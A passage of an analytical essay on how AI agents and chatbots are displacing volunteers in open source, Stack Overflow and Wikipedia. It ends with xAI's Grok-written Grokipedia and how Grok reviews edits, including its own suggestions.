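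Ghostty restricts outsiders less. In January 2026 its founder, Mitchell Hashimoto, limited AI-assisted pull requests to issues that the maintainers had already accepted, according to Continue's *We're Losing Open Contribution* (2026). Newcomers now need a maintainer to vouch for them once, before their first pull request. A stranger can still become a contributor, but she must get to know a maintainer before she can show what she can do.

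Only the Symfony experiment is explicitly based on the comparison in the formula. Swamp's guide cites the risk of someone slipping harmful code into the program, and Ladybird's founder cites trust and responsibility. Using agents to write code probably made these decisions easier, because a project that needed outsiders' work would find it harder to act on such worries. But the five cases don't show that maintainers closed their projects mainly to save time.

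GitHub has made such restrictions easy to apply. In February 2026 it let projects turn off pull requests or limit them to collaborators, who have permission to change the project directly (GitHub, 2026). In June it capped how many pull requests each outsider may have open, with exemptions for trusted contributors. Pull requests that an agent opens count towards its user's limit (GitHub, *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*). The cap slows down people who send patches in bulk but hardly affects a beginner with one patch, so it harms recruitment much less than closing pull requests does.

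Later in June, GitHub also let projects restrict issue creation to collaborators, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *New GitHub Switch Limits Repo Issue Creation to Collaborators Only* (2026). A project that uses both restrictions has closed off the main way outsiders could still take part in a stewardship community.

Laravel, another web framework, did the opposite of Symfony Language Tools. In September its creator, Taylor Otwell, turned off issues on most of its smaller packages and asked people who found a bug to submit a fix written by an agent. According to Barnes, in *Taylor disabled GitHub Issues on most Laravel open-source packages*, Otwell did not mind if the code was poor, because a pull request still documents the problem. A maintainer writing in *No more issues* (2026) thought the change mainly benefited maintainers. Users must now run an agent to report a fault, and their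 code may be replaced afterwards.

Otwell's choice shows that maintainers disagree about whether a report or a patch is easier to handle, but in both arrangements the outsider mainly supplies knowledge of the problem. Robles and German point out that under a closed model, users who need something the maintainers do not care about can only ask for it, whereas before they could write it themselves and improve its chances of adoption.

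### Ladybird before and after it closed

Ladybird gives the clearest view of such a change because its monthly newsletters counted contributors before it closed. A nonprofit develops the browser, and sponsors pay for a small full-time team. Ladybird (2024) reported merging 378 pull requests from 72 contributors in October 2024. Ladybird (2026) reported 333 from 35 contributors in April 2026, seven of them new. Merged pull requests per person had risen from about five to nearly ten, and in May the project merged 464 pull requests.

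The figures suggest that the project needed fewer people to make about the same number of changes, and that the number of contributors had fallen before the maintainers excluded anyone. But two months are too few to establish a trend, and a pull request can contain one line or thousands.

Agents may explain part of the rise in output per person. In February 2026 Andreas Kling, the founder of the Ladybird browser, used Claude Code and Codex to translate its JavaScript engine, which runs the programs inside web pages, into the language Rust. Slashdot's *Ladybird Browser Stops Accepting Public Pull Requests* quotes his account. He chose what to translate and in what order, and guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts. The new code's output had to match the old code's byte for byte. He finished about 25,000 lines in two weeks and thought the work would have taken him far longer by hand.

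Translating a program is close to the best case for an agent. A computer can do most of the checking by comparing the new version with the old one, so *A* in the formula is small. A new feature has no older version to compare it with, so a maintainer must judge more of it herself. Kling's two-week port is therefore good evidence about ports but weaker evidence about the features that outsiders often want to add.

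Ladybird stopped accepting public pull requests on 5 June 2026 and closed the open ones. Kling (2026) explained the decision in *Changing How We Develop Ladybird*. Like other maintainers, he could no longer treat a large patch as a sign of good faith. A browser handles untrusted material from the whole internet, so a single hidden fault could expose its users. Attackers in open source have also spent years earning maintainers' trust in order to abuse it. Kling also wanted the people who add code to be responsible for it. He ruled out sending patches through issues, email or modified copies of the browser.

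He wrote that whether a person had typed the code was "beside the point". A careful volunteer who wrote every line by hand lost the same right as someone who pasted in an agent's work.

Ladybird has continued to develop quickly since the closure. In August it replaced the part of the browser that works out how pages should look, and its score on StyleBench, a speed test for that job, rose from about 3.5 to 83. The browser also passed 9,657 more of the standard tests for web browsers that month, compared with a gain of 108 in July. Both months came after the closure, so the closure doesn't explain the difference between them, and nobody knows how fast the browser would have improved with outsiders' help. But the results show that a small team with agents could make rapid progress without that help.

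This displaced the volunteers who wrote code. At April's rate, about 84 new people a year would have contributed code to Ladybird, and now none can. AI was only one cause, since Kling also wanted tighter control before the browser's first public release.

That release came on 23 November. In *Ladybird is now in alpha* (2026), Kling invited people to report broken websites and crashes, which they can do from inside the browser. The project also asks on its website for "reductions", in which someone cuts a failing web page down to the smallest example that still fails. This takes skill and saves the maintainers a lot of time. More people may now help Ladybird than did in 2024, but outsiders cannot change its code.

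Swamp has reported even faster work. Its founder, Adam Jacob, went from a team of 18 to five and released 900 versions in four weeks, according to the podcast Changelog & Friends. That is about 32 a day, though the number of releases is weak evidence of how useful they were. Jacob also said he would never accept a pull request. Swamp therefore had no outside programmers to lose, but its policy keeps out people who might have joined.

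### Fewer starter tasks

Projects that still accept outsiders' code have also become harder to join. Many label simple tasks "good first issue" to attract beginners. *A Longitudinal Analysis of Good First Issue Practices and Newcomer Pull Requests* (Hoshikawa, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) covers 406,826 issues, 3,300 of them with such a label, from 37 popular projects between July 2021 and June 2025. It also covers 1,117 pull requests for these tasks from people contributing to a project for the first time.

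| | July 2022 to June 2023 | July 2024 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Issues labelled as starter tasks | 0.87% | 0.57% |
| Starter tasks that newcomers took up | 28.9% | 27.7% |
| Newcomers' pull requests merged | 61.9% | 42.2% |

Newcomers were as interested as before, but projects offered fewer tasks and accepted a smaller share of their work. If newcomers sent one pull request for each task they took up, the two declines together would have cut their merged pull requests from about 16 per 10,000 issues in the earlier year to seven in the later one.

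The fall in the merge rate may be smaller than it looks. Hoshikawa and colleagues counted pull requests that were still open as not merged. If projects eventually accepted all of those from the last year, that year's merge rate would reach 52.8%. Newcomers also worked on fewer bug fixes, which projects accept more often than other work, but by a rough calculation this accounts for only about three percentage points of the drop. The acceptance rate for bug fixes fell from 83.5% to 45.9%, while the rate for new features stayed at around 54%.

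The decline in starter tasks began in January 2024, about a year before Claude Code appeared, so maintainers' use of agents cannot have started it. Spam better explains the decline in some projects. The video downloader yt-dlp labelled far fewer starter tasks after it introduced protections against spam in August 2024. The game engine Godot labelled none for 17 months, during which it rewrote its guidelines to reduce spam. But Next.js, a web framework, labelled fewer without any visible change of policy.

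This evidence therefore fits the flood of weak submissions better than the idea that maintainers no longer needed help. It also ends in June 2025, before the projects described above closed. Some of the "newcomers" were experienced programmers who were new only to that project, so the figures don't separate out what happens to beginners.

### Mentors who have to check

Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source projects under mentors, and some of them later return as mentors. More than 1,000 organisations have taken part since 2005. For *Mentorship, Interrupted* (2026), Xing, Feng and colleagues screened the mentors' private mailing list from November 2022 to March 2026 and found 15 discussions about generative AI, with 194 replies. They then interviewed 15 mentors and administrators with differing opinions of AI.

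Mentors had relied on applicants' proposals and first patches to judge what they could do. One chose an applicant whose proposal "looked correct" and later found the person could not use Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and received an AI-generated answer. A contributor told the same mentor they could not send more pull requests until their AI allowance renewed.

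Mentors responded by checking more. Some had applicants write code on a shared screen during interviews, and some gave more weight to months of earlier contributions. This took time they would otherwise have spent teaching. One mentor ran extra tests when contributors disclosed using AI, and said this made reviews take perhaps 20% to 30% longer. One organisation withdrew from the programme because it could not cope with the extra work.

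AI also helped mentors. One used it to list unanswered questions, and another to answer newcomers' questions faster. Automated first reviews gave contributors quick feedback, although one mentor found that they caught errors of form but missed misunderstandings of what the program was supposed to do.

Xing and colleagues found that a project's rule on AI affects how much of this work is wasted. If the project bans AI, mentors must guess whether AI wrote the code, which they considered nearly impossible. If it instead requires contributors to understand their code, mentors can enforce the rule and teach at the same time by asking why a contributor chose one approach over another.

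The interviews cannot show how common these problems are, because mentors who join a discussion about AI are likely to have had trouble with it, and the researchers interviewed no newcomers. Three of the six researchers work at Google, which runs the programme, though they reported much that reflects badly on it. Mentors who no longer trusted a single patch as a way to judge someone looked at the person's record of contributions over time. A project that accepts no outside patches gives strangers no chance to build such a record.

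### Whether a few people were always enough

A common reply is that open source never depended much on outsiders, because a small core already wrote most of the code around 2000. Robles and German also note that some projects restricted who could write code long before AI. On this view, agents have only made it easier to see that a few people do most of the work.

The reply is right that a project loses little code. If three-quarters of its contributors each sent one small patch, an agent can probably replace those patches in an afternoon. But those contributors are most of the project's volunteers, and the project has turned them away. They lose the satisfaction of seeing their work in a program they use, which was reward enough for many of them.

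The reply is weaker on where those few maintainers come from. "Many of us also came up through open source by sending patches," Kling wrote in announcing that Ladybird would no longer accept patches from outsiders. In October 2024 the project had appointed Tim Flynn, a longtime independent contributor, to its board, partly to make sure that it stayed welcoming to outside programmers. If only one in 50 of Ladybird's 84 yearly newcomers had become a maintainer, the project would still have gained one or two a year, enough to matter to a small team.

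Ladybird, OpenAI and System Initiative have the money to advertise for staff. If a project that depends on unpaid maintainers stopped accepting outside code, it would have to find people willing to take over code they had never been allowed to change. This may be why the best-known projects to close to outsiders have paid developers, and it is a reason to doubt that most volunteer projects will copy them.

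When agents write the code, one person can make most of a project's changes. The open-source directory ecosyste.ms lists 1,732 changes made in a year by five people to what appears to be Swamp's code, and one of them made 1,487 (86%). Such a project looks healthy as long as that person stays. Fred Schott, who works on the web framework Astro, raised the problem with Latent Space, asking what happens to an ever-narrower project when its maintainers go on vacation.

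Agents might also make succession easier. A new maintainer could ask one to explain unfamiliar code, and users whose requests are refused could keep their own version up to date with less work. But a newcomer would still have to decide which changes to accept and take responsibility for the result. People used to learn to do this by having their own patches reviewed.

Land trusts deliberately train their future stewards, and Robles and German think closed projects will have to do the same. Ghostty's system preserves part of the old route from outsider to maintainer, though it may favour people who resemble the maintainers or already know them. Latent Space suggests that discussing issues could build enough trust for maintainers to invite someone in. Ladybird has refused outside code only since June 2026, so nobody yet knows whether its bug reporters will eventually replace its current programmers.

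## Readers and users who stop visiting, and the supply of new volunteers

Ladybird's maintainers closed one of the ways outsiders used to join the project. A project that welcomes everyone can also run short of recruits if potential volunteers stop visiting it.

Henner describes how Wikipedia has usually found its editors. Somebody reads an article, notices a mistake or a gap, clicks "edit" and becomes a contributor. The number of recruits is then the product of three numbers:

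new regular editors = *V* × *e* × *k*

Here *V* is the number of visits, *e* is the share of visits that lead to a first edit, and *k* is the share of first-time editors who stay. A wiki with 10 million visits a month gains 20 regular editors a month if one visit in 10,000 leads to a first edit and one new editor in 50 stays. Automated reverts and warnings reduce *k*. Chatbots reduce *V* because a person who gets an answer from one doesn't see the article or its edit button, even if the model learned the answer from Wikipedia.

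Henner cites Stanford research that found a click-through rate of 0.33% from AI chatbots, compared with 8.6% from Google Search. Google's results now often begin with an AI summary. In a randomised experiment with 1,065 Chrome users, these summaries cut clicks to other sites by 39.8%, according to PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026). Neither figure is specific to Wikipedia, but both suggest that AI answers keep many people from visiting the sites they draw on.

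Losing readers can also discourage the editors a project already has, as China's block on Chinese Wikipedia suggested.

### Stack Overflow before and after ChatGPT

Stack Overflow is a website where programmers ask questions and other programmers answer them without pay. Since 2008, its users have posted about 24 million questions and 36 million answers. Visitors who cannot find an answer post a new question, which others with the same problem can later read along with the replies. If they ask a chatbot instead, the site can lose that question as well as the visit.

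KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) took these monthly counts from the site's public database.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT came out | 109,120 |
| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The number of questions had already fallen by 47% when ChatGPT appeared. Many programmers blamed the site's moderators, who closed questions quickly and could be harsh to beginners. PPC Land mentions research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which were closed, got no response or received a negative score without explanation.

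But the earlier decline was much slower, averaging about 7% a year from 2014 and about 15% a year between 2020 and 2022. If the 2020–2022 rate had continued, Stack Overflow would have received around 58,000 questions in September 2026, sixty times as many as it did.

The counts are approximate. They leave out deleted questions, and older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the real fall is probably steeper. In August, PPC Land counted 1,076 questions for June 2026, but in October KIberblick counted 1,705 for the same month. Deletions cannot explain an increase, so something else also affects the monthly figures. Neither problem is nearly large enough to explain a fall of 99% since November 2022.

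*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) tries to separate ChatGPT's effect from the older decline by comparing Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were about mathematics, which the free version of ChatGPT was then bad at. The others were Segmentfault, a Chinese site for programmers, and the Russian edition of Stack Overflow. ChatGPT was officially unavailable in China and Russia, so people there needed a workaround to use it.

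The study used difference-in-differences to compare the number of questions and answers posted each week on Stack Overflow and on other sites from January 2022 to May 2023. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, activity on Stack Overflow was on average 15% lower than it would have been if it had followed the trend on the other sites. The gap grew as more people adopted ChatGPT and reached about 25% by the end of April 2023. Weekly posts fell by a third, from about 60,000 to 40,000, so activity would have fallen by roughly 11% even without ChatGPT.

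The 25% is probably an underestimate, because some people in Russia and China, and some mathematicians, did use ChatGPT, which may have reduced activity on the comparison sites too. Burtch and colleagues (2024) used a different method in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities* and found a fall of about 20% within 15 weeks, according to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues.

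Nobody has an equally good estimate for the years since. Models soon became available in Russia and China and improved at mathematics, so the four sites no longer worked as a comparison group unaffected by AI. The later collapse in questions is too large and fast for the old trend to explain. Some questions may have moved to public places the database doesn't cover, such as the discussion pages that many open-source projects now run on GitHub.

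### Which questions disappeared

In its first six months, ChatGPT removed good questions as well as poor ones, which makes the loss matter more. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues used readers' votes to measure quality and found that the share of badly rated questions stayed the same.

Posting fell most among people who had written between one and 100 posts, by about 22% relative to the comparison sites. It fell by about 15% among those who had written more than 100, and by 8% among first-time users. Burtch and colleagues, however, found a sharp fall among new users, and neither team could explain the difference.

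Experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues suggest that answering brought less recognition once fewer programmers were there to see the answers. A later study by Kenny Ching of the University of Auckland is consistent with this. It followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months and found that those with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate, according to The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026). Chatbots could drive these experts away without giving better answers, by answering enough questions to leave them little to do.

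In *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) sampled 54,600 questions about the programming language Python and sorted them by difficulty using a language model they had checked against human judgments. The share of basic questions fell from about 33% before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while the share of advanced questions rose from 15% to 54%.

Advanced questions rose only as a share of all questions. Across 30 programming languages, the number of questions was about 80% below its earlier trend by late 2025. If the Python shares hold for the other languages, about 33 of every 100 questions the trend predicted would have been basic and 15 advanced. Only 20 arrived, of which one was basic and 11 were advanced. Relative to the trend, the site would have lost about 96% of its basic questions and a little over a quarter of its advanced ones.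 The trend was already falling, so advanced questions also fell steeply from their actual 2022 numbers.

Basic questions disappeared mainly on subjects that Stack Overflow had already covered thoroughly, which gave models plenty to learn from. Rarer subjects made up a larger share of the remaining questions. For example, the share of Python questions about OpenAI's programming interface rose from 0.008% to 0.15%. Volunteers may remain useful where models have little to learn from, but this now seems to sustain little activity, with fewer than 1,000 questions a month left on all subjects combined. Models can also read a new program's code and documentation directly, though it is unclear how well this replaces people's reports of what went wrong.

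Asking a chatbot instead of a forum is better for the person with the problem, who gets an answer in seconds and doesn't have a moderator close the question as a duplicate. But the answer stays in a private chat, so the next person with the same problem has to ask again. Beginners also lose the easy questions they used to read and sometimes answer.

Stack Overflow banned answers written by ChatGPT within a week of the chatbot's release. The ban kept much machine-written text off the site but did not give people a reason to keep asking questions there. In late October 2026 the company's head of community wrote that predictions of its death "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", as Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reported. The company and its archive may well last for years, but few people are still adding to the archive. That makes the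 site the clearest example of AI displacing volunteers, even though it bans AI-written answers.

Other communities may not decline as Stack Overflow did. Han and colleagues cite research showing no comparable drop on Reddit, a discussion site where people also go for company. Most people asked questions on Stack Overflow because they were stuck, and they had no reason to ask once something else solved the problem. In Benkler's terms, their reward was mostly the solution, with little enjoyment (*H*) or companionship (*SP*) to bring them back.

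### Wikipedia's readers and registrations

Wikipedia has lost a much smaller share of its visitors. Human traffic fell by 8% in a year, according to PPC Land, while total visits rose because AI companies and others sent more programs to copy its pages. Total visits are therefore a poor measure of how many people might start editing.

Henner's yearly figures for human page views cover all Wikimedia projects. They are set so that 2016 equals 100.

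| 2016 | 2018 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 98 | 103 | 99 | 94 | 98 | 97 | 91 |

Page views in 2022 were already six points below the 2016 level, and ChatGPT was available for only the last month of that year. They rose in 2023, ChatGPT's first full year. The fall from 97 to 91 between 2024 and 2025 is the first that AI could plausibly explain, and it is close to the 8% that PPC Land gives. ChatGPT therefore cannot have caused the first six of the nine points lost since 2016, but the later loss was larger than three points because page views had risen in 2023.

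Henner's figures for 2025 cover only the months available when he wrote. He also quotes the web analytics company Similarweb, which estimated that daily visits fell by about 23% between 2022 and 2025. Similarweb measures traffic from outside the site, while Wikimedia counts page views on its own servers and removes the bots it can identify. Any bots Wikimedia misses would make its human audience look larger than it is, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of figures.

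Registrations fell much further than page views. An average of 317,000 people a month opened an account in 2016, 286,000 in 2021 and 202,000 in 2025, a fall of 36% over nine years. If registrations had fallen in proportion to page views, there would have been about 289,000 a month in 2025. Fewer views account for only about a quarter of the loss. The rest came from a drop in the registration rate, from about 20 accounts per million page views to about 14.

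Part of the explanation may be that readers moved to phones, which accounted for 62% of English Wikipedia's traffic in 2016 and 74% in 2025. Visits on phones are shorter, and a reader looking up one fact is less likely to open an account. AI could also have lowered the rate if the readers who turned to chatbots were the curious, technically confident ones who would otherwise have become editors. Page views are not enough to distinguish these explanations because they don't show who opened the pages.

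The timing of the decline does not show whether AI caused it, either. Monthly registrations fell by 31,000 between 2016 and 2021 and by 84,000 between 2021 and 2025, so nearly three-quarters of the decline came in the later period. But that period includes most of 2022, before ChatGPT was released. Registrations had also jumped by 28% early in the pandemic and may still have been unusually high in 2021.

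The number of regular editors on English Wikipedia has fallen from a peak of 56,400 in 2007 to a little over 30,000, a decline that began 15 years before ChatGPT. A drop in registrations would take years to show up in that count. Suppose a wiki has 100 regular editors, loses a tenth each year and recruits ten replacements. If recruitment falls by 36%, to 6.4 a year, the wiki still has 96 editors after one year and 85 after five, but the number keeps falling towards 64. Stable editor numbers today are therefore weak evidence that Wikipedia has enough newcomers.

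### Twenty-five years of edits

Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues (2026) examined editing on English Wikipedia from January 2001 to July 2025. They separated edits by type of page, because editors also discuss articles, write to each other and debate policy. They tested whether the balance between these activities and article editing changed when ChatGPT came out.

| Type of page | Monthly edits since the peak | Monthly editors since the peak | Edits after ChatGPT, relative to articles | Editors after ChatGPT, relative to articles |
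|---|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | −55% | −69% | baseline | baseline |
| Discussion of articles | −45% | −75% | +11% | −8% |
| Messages between editors | −77% | −73% | no clear change | no clear change |
| Policies and project pages | −68% | −70% | −22% | −13% |
| Discussion of policies | −78% | −78% | −25% | −21% |

Most activity peaked around 2007, so most of the long-run losses came long before language models. The last two columns show a drop in policy work after ChatGPT's release, when Wikipedia needed rules on AI, but part of that drop would have happened anyway. Policy pages had been losing edits faster than articles for years, and the equation behind those columns gives every type of page the same trend over time.

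The researchers also compared the month-to-month changes before and after the release and found no lasting change in the trend for edits, editors or new editors on any type of page. Monthly counts vary a lot, so this test could miss a small effect, but it doesn't support the idea that AI is steadily reducing activity on Wikipedia's discussion pages.

Because the study uses articles as its baseline, it cannot detect an effect on article editing. If ChatGPT had cut every kind of editing by 10%, the ratios between them would not have changed and the study would have found no effect. Reeves and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot comment on article edits. Their finding of "little evidence" that AI changed existing trends therefore applies to the balance between types of work and is weak evidence about the total amount.

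They state that their data contain 18,241,443,327 edits, which must be wrong, because English Wikipedia had received only about 1.2 billion by June 2024. According to Henner's numbers, registered human editors on all Wikimedia projects together averaged at most about 21.6 million edits a month to content pages in any year. Even if these editors had kept up that rate every month since January 2001, they would have made only about 6.4 billion edits across hundreds of wikis.

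The researchers removed 233 million edits by people without accounts, which they described as 1.28% of the data. Out of 1.2 billion edits, that is nearly a fifth, so the study left out far more of Wikipedia's casual editing than 1.28%. The error may affect only the stated total. If the monthly counts are also too high, the percentage changes would still hold as long as the excess was spread evenly across time and types of page.

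By June 2025 only 0.8% of active editors took part in policy discussions, down from about 7% at the peak. The most active 1% of editors did a growing share of the work on every type of page except policy pages. The 46 people who voted on the ban on machine-written articles therefore belonged to a group that had been shrinking for years. AI did not cause that decline, but the group now has more to decide because of it.

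### Articles that a chatbot could have written

*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024), an earlier paper by Reeves and others, compared activity in 12 language editions before and after ChatGPT's release. Page views fell significantly only in the Swedish edition. Most editions showed no significant change in the number of editors, though a few had fewer edits. These totals combine every subject, so readers could stop visiting some articles without much change in the total.

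*Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu et al., 2025) compared Wikipedia articles with what ChatGPT produced on the same subjects. If the chatbot replaces Wikipedia, people should lose interest first in articles whose content it can reproduce. Among articles up to six months old, views and edits hardly changed after ChatGPT's release for those similar to its output, but rose for dissimilar ones.

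The two studies are compatible, because one group of articles can fall behind another without total editing falling. Suppose articles similar to ChatGPT's output and articles unlike it each received 100 edits a month before its release, and afterwards the similar articles still received 100 while the others received 110. The comparison would suggest that ChatGPT had reduced editing of similar articles by about 9%, even though neither group had lost edits. This estimate is fair only if edits to the similar articles would otherwise have grown as much as edits to the others. They might not have, because new articles unlike ChatGPT's output may be about recent events, which it could not have learned about and which attract readers regardless.

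Song and colleagues summarise the research as showing muted effects on editing and mixed effects on readership. Wikipedia might differ from Stack Overflow because only a tiny proportion of its readers ever edit, and most of its work comes from a core of people who enjoy it. Those people can go on editing after the casual readers leave, but fewer new volunteers will later join them.

These studies also end too early to measure the current effect. Lyu's comparison and the 12-edition study cover the months around ChatGPT's release, when it often invented facts and could not search the web. The largest fall in Wikipedia's page views came in 2025.

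### When an agent uses the software

Users of open-source software also often stop visiting the projects they still benefit from. A programmer used to choose a package (a reusable piece of software), read its documentation and report faults. In "vibe coding", she tells an AI agent what she wants, and the agent selects and combines the packages, so she may never learn which ones it used.

Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for designing web pages, shows how far use and visits can come apart. Its downloads have risen steadily, but its creator, Adam Wathan, reported in January 2026 that traffic to the documentation had fallen by about 40% since early 2023 and revenue by close to 80%. Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, built an economic model of what happens if many projects go the same way. In the model, people make four decisions:

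1. A developer decides whether to write a package. She pays for this in time before she knows how good the result will be.
2. Once she sees its quality, she decides whether to share it. Sharing costs more time for packaging, documentation and upkeep, so she does it only if she expects enough reward from users.
3. Each user chooses a package, taking account of its quality and how well it suits her.
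4. The user then decides whether to work with the package directly or through an AI agent.

The share of users who choose an agent is

*v* = *ζ*<sup>*θ*</sup> / (1 + *ζ*<sup>*θ*</sup>)

where *ζ* is how productive the agent is compared with direct use, and *θ* is how readily people switch when one method gets better. At *ζ* = 1 half of them use an agent.

In Koren and colleagues' model, AI makes every package more useful by a factor of (1 − *v*)<sup>−1/*θ*</sup>. This lowers the cost of writing new packages, because developers are users too. But they assume that only direct users reward a developer, by reading her documentation, noticing her name or buying something from her, so her reward per user falls to 1 − *v* of what it was.

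In the model, the number of shared packages is proportional to the reward per user divided by the cost of sharing, because the total reward must cover the cost of sharing every package. If the total falls by 70%, it covers 70% fewer packages.

At the paper's preferred values, with 70% of users working through agents and *θ* = 3, agents are about a third more productive than direct use. Having the option of an agent makes each package about 49% more useful, which cuts the cost of writing a new one by about 12%. The developer's reward falls by 70%. The paper's formulas then give 74% fewer people writing packages and 70% fewer packages shared. Users have better tools, but they end up about 36% worse off because they have so few packages to choose from.

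In the model, while only developers use agents and ordinary users still visit projects directly, the reward for writing packages stays the same, writing them takes less work, and about 16% more people write them. The model predicts that this boom will be followed by a contraction as ordinary users start using agents too.

### Rewards that do not depend on visits

The contraction depends on the assumption that rewards come only from direct users. Koren and colleagues also examine what happens if some income comes from elsewhere, such as grants or contracts with large companies. The table shows what their formulas give for the same case with different shares of this outside income.

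| Share of reward that does not depend on direct use | People writing packages | Packages shared | Benefit to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −74% | −70% | −36% |
| Half | −32% | −35% | +14% |
| 84% | no change | −11% | +44% |
| All | +16% | no change | +57% |

Koren and colleagues emphasise that 84% of developers' reward must be independent of visits to keep as many people writing packages as before. They doubt that companies and foundations provide enough money for this. But users do better than before once a little more than a third of the reward is independent of visits, because more capable tools make up for a smaller choice of packages. In the model, open source can therefore lose many of its developers while most of its users gain, which is displacement, but much less dramatic than the paper's title suggests.

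The independent share varies by maintainer. Daniel Stenberg and some of his curl colleagues live on support contracts, and companies employ many of the people who work on Linux. Neither kind of income depends on how many people read the documentation. Koren and colleagues cite a survey estimate that organisations contribute 7.7 billion dollars a year to open source, mostly as employees' time.

The model leaves out two reasons unpaid programmers contribute: they want to fix their own software, and they enjoy the work. These reasons don't depend on visitors, but reputation and the satisfaction of hearing from users do. A loss of visitors would therefore most affect people who maintain a popular package for the attention it brings or who sell something to its visitors.

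Tailwind belongs to the second group, and its revenue fell about twice as much as its traffic. If the model's assumption were exactly right, both would have fallen by the same proportion. One possible reason they didn't is that AI competes with what Tailwind sells as well as diverting its visitors. Tailwind is only one company, though, and we can't tell from its founder's figures how much of the loss AI caused.

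The number of users is also fixed in the model. If agents brought in people who could not program before, a project could keep the same number of direct users even as they became a much smaller share of the total. With 70% of use going through agents, total use would have to more than triple to keep direct use constant. Tailwind's documentation lost readers even though its popularity grew.

The paper's estimate of how much AI helps developers may be too low. In the model, AI reduces the work of writing software only by making existing packages easier to use, which is the source of the 12% figure. By late 2026 agents were writing large parts of new programs themselves, as they did when Andreas Kling used them to translate Ladybird's JavaScript engine in two weeks. According to the model's formulas, if writing a package took about 84% less labour, the number of people writing packages would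 return to its old level and users would be about as well off as before.

Even so, the number of shared packages would be 70% lower, because in the model it depends on how much effort it takes to share a package, not to write one. To restore that number, AI would have to reduce the work of documenting and maintaining a package by as much as it reduces the reward for sharing it. For curl's maintainers, AI has instead added work, with more reports to judge and more bugs to fix.

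None of this measures what has happened to open source. Koren and colleagues took some of their values from other settings, including a study of how the variety of video games affected demand for consoles. They also leave out teamwork, and so the help that users give. A direct user who reports a fault may later fix one and eventually become a maintainer, and a grant to the existing maintainer does not replace that user. Their main proposal is that AI companies share subscription income with the packages their agents use, as Spotify pays musicians. This could likewise pay the people already doing the work without bringing anyone new to the project.

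The evidence on whether users are withdrawing from open-source projects is mixed. Afroz and colleagues found an unexpected fall in issues in 2025, which could mean that people are asking an agent for help instead of the maintainers. But that result was less reliable than their others, and the same projects received more pull requests than forecast. Many of the people who stopped reading documentation may still be sending code, though fewer of them will have learned how the project works first.

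## Encyclopedias written by a model

On 27 October 2025, xAI launched Grokipedia, a public encyclopedia in which a model writes the articles and decides which corrections to accept. This makes it the most direct test so far of replacing volunteers. Elon Musk promised that it would exceed Wikipedia "by several orders of magnitude in breadth, depth and accuracy", as Tuquero (2025) reported for PolitiFact.

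### How Grok writes and changes articles

Grok, xAI's language model, used Wikipedia as the starting point for Grokipedia. UTS described a plan in which Grok would sort the statements on a page into true, partly true and false, work out what was missing, and rewrite the page. Adair (2026) reports in *Elon Musk’s Grokipedia is littered with mistakes* that Musk said his programmers had told Grok to go through Wikipedia's million most popular articles and "add, modify, and delete". xAI has not published its method, so most of what outsiders know comes from studying the articles.

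Readers cannot edit Grokipedia, but they can suggest a correction by logging in, highlighting the passage and filling in a form. Grok approves or rejects the suggestion, and a public log records the decision. In the first few months a decision typically took about three minutes, according to DiResta and Robertson (2026), in *Grokipedia Stopped Reviewing Edits in April. It Didn’t Tell Anyone*.

Grok also reviews its own suggestions. By early 2026 it was making more than three-quarters of all suggestions, and it accepted about two-thirds of its own and 70% of those from people, according to CJR's *Grok Is Now Editing Itself* (2026). In one case it proposed adding a refused television interview to the biography of the congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, then rejected the addition as too minor. Two Wikipedia editors might have the same disagreement, but here the same model suggests and reviews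 the edit, so its factual errors are likely to survive.

### How much comes from Wikipedia

For *What did Elon change?*, Triedman and Mantzarlis (2025) downloaded 883,858 articles, nearly the whole encyclopedia, in the three days after its launch. Of these, 56% carried a notice crediting Wikipedia, whose licence requires one. The researchers cut each article into short passages, used a model to turn each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and used these lists to score the article's similarity to its Wikipedia version. Two passages with identical wording score 1. Articles with the notice scored 0.90 on average, and the others 0.77.

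Independent articles on the same subject also score highly, so a score of 0.77 does not mean that Grok copied 77% of the text. In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had GPT-5 mini, a small model, write articles from its training alone. On 1,000 heavily edited subjects, its articles scored 0.77 against Wikipedia on a similar measure, and Grokipedia's scored 0.81. The two differed more in exact wording, with Grokipedia's articles sharing three-word sequences with Wikipedia about three times as often.

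Some Grokipedia passages are plainly copied from Wikipedia. Its page on an Indian power station repeated Wikipedia's slip "Commissioned on 1996" without crediting Wikipedia. According to *To wiki, perchance to groki*, a review of recent research by Bayer and Mitchsavl (2026), Grok tended to rewrite pages with recent controversies and leave very popular ones unchanged.

*Epistemic Substitution* (2025) describes later versions of Grokipedia as relying less directly on Wikipedia's text. But even a model that doesn't consult Wikipedia while writing has probably learned from it in training. According to the same paper, Wikipedia made up 3% of the weighted training mix for GPT-3, an early language model. xAI has not disclosed what data it used to train Grok.

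Grokipedia also drew on the work of Wikipedia's volunteers to choose its subjects. At launch, it had about 12% as many articles as English Wikipedia, but the Wikipedia articles on the same subjects received 69% of English Wikipedia's page views. xAI could pick the subjects people wanted because editors had already covered them and page views showed which ones people read.

### Working from the sources directly

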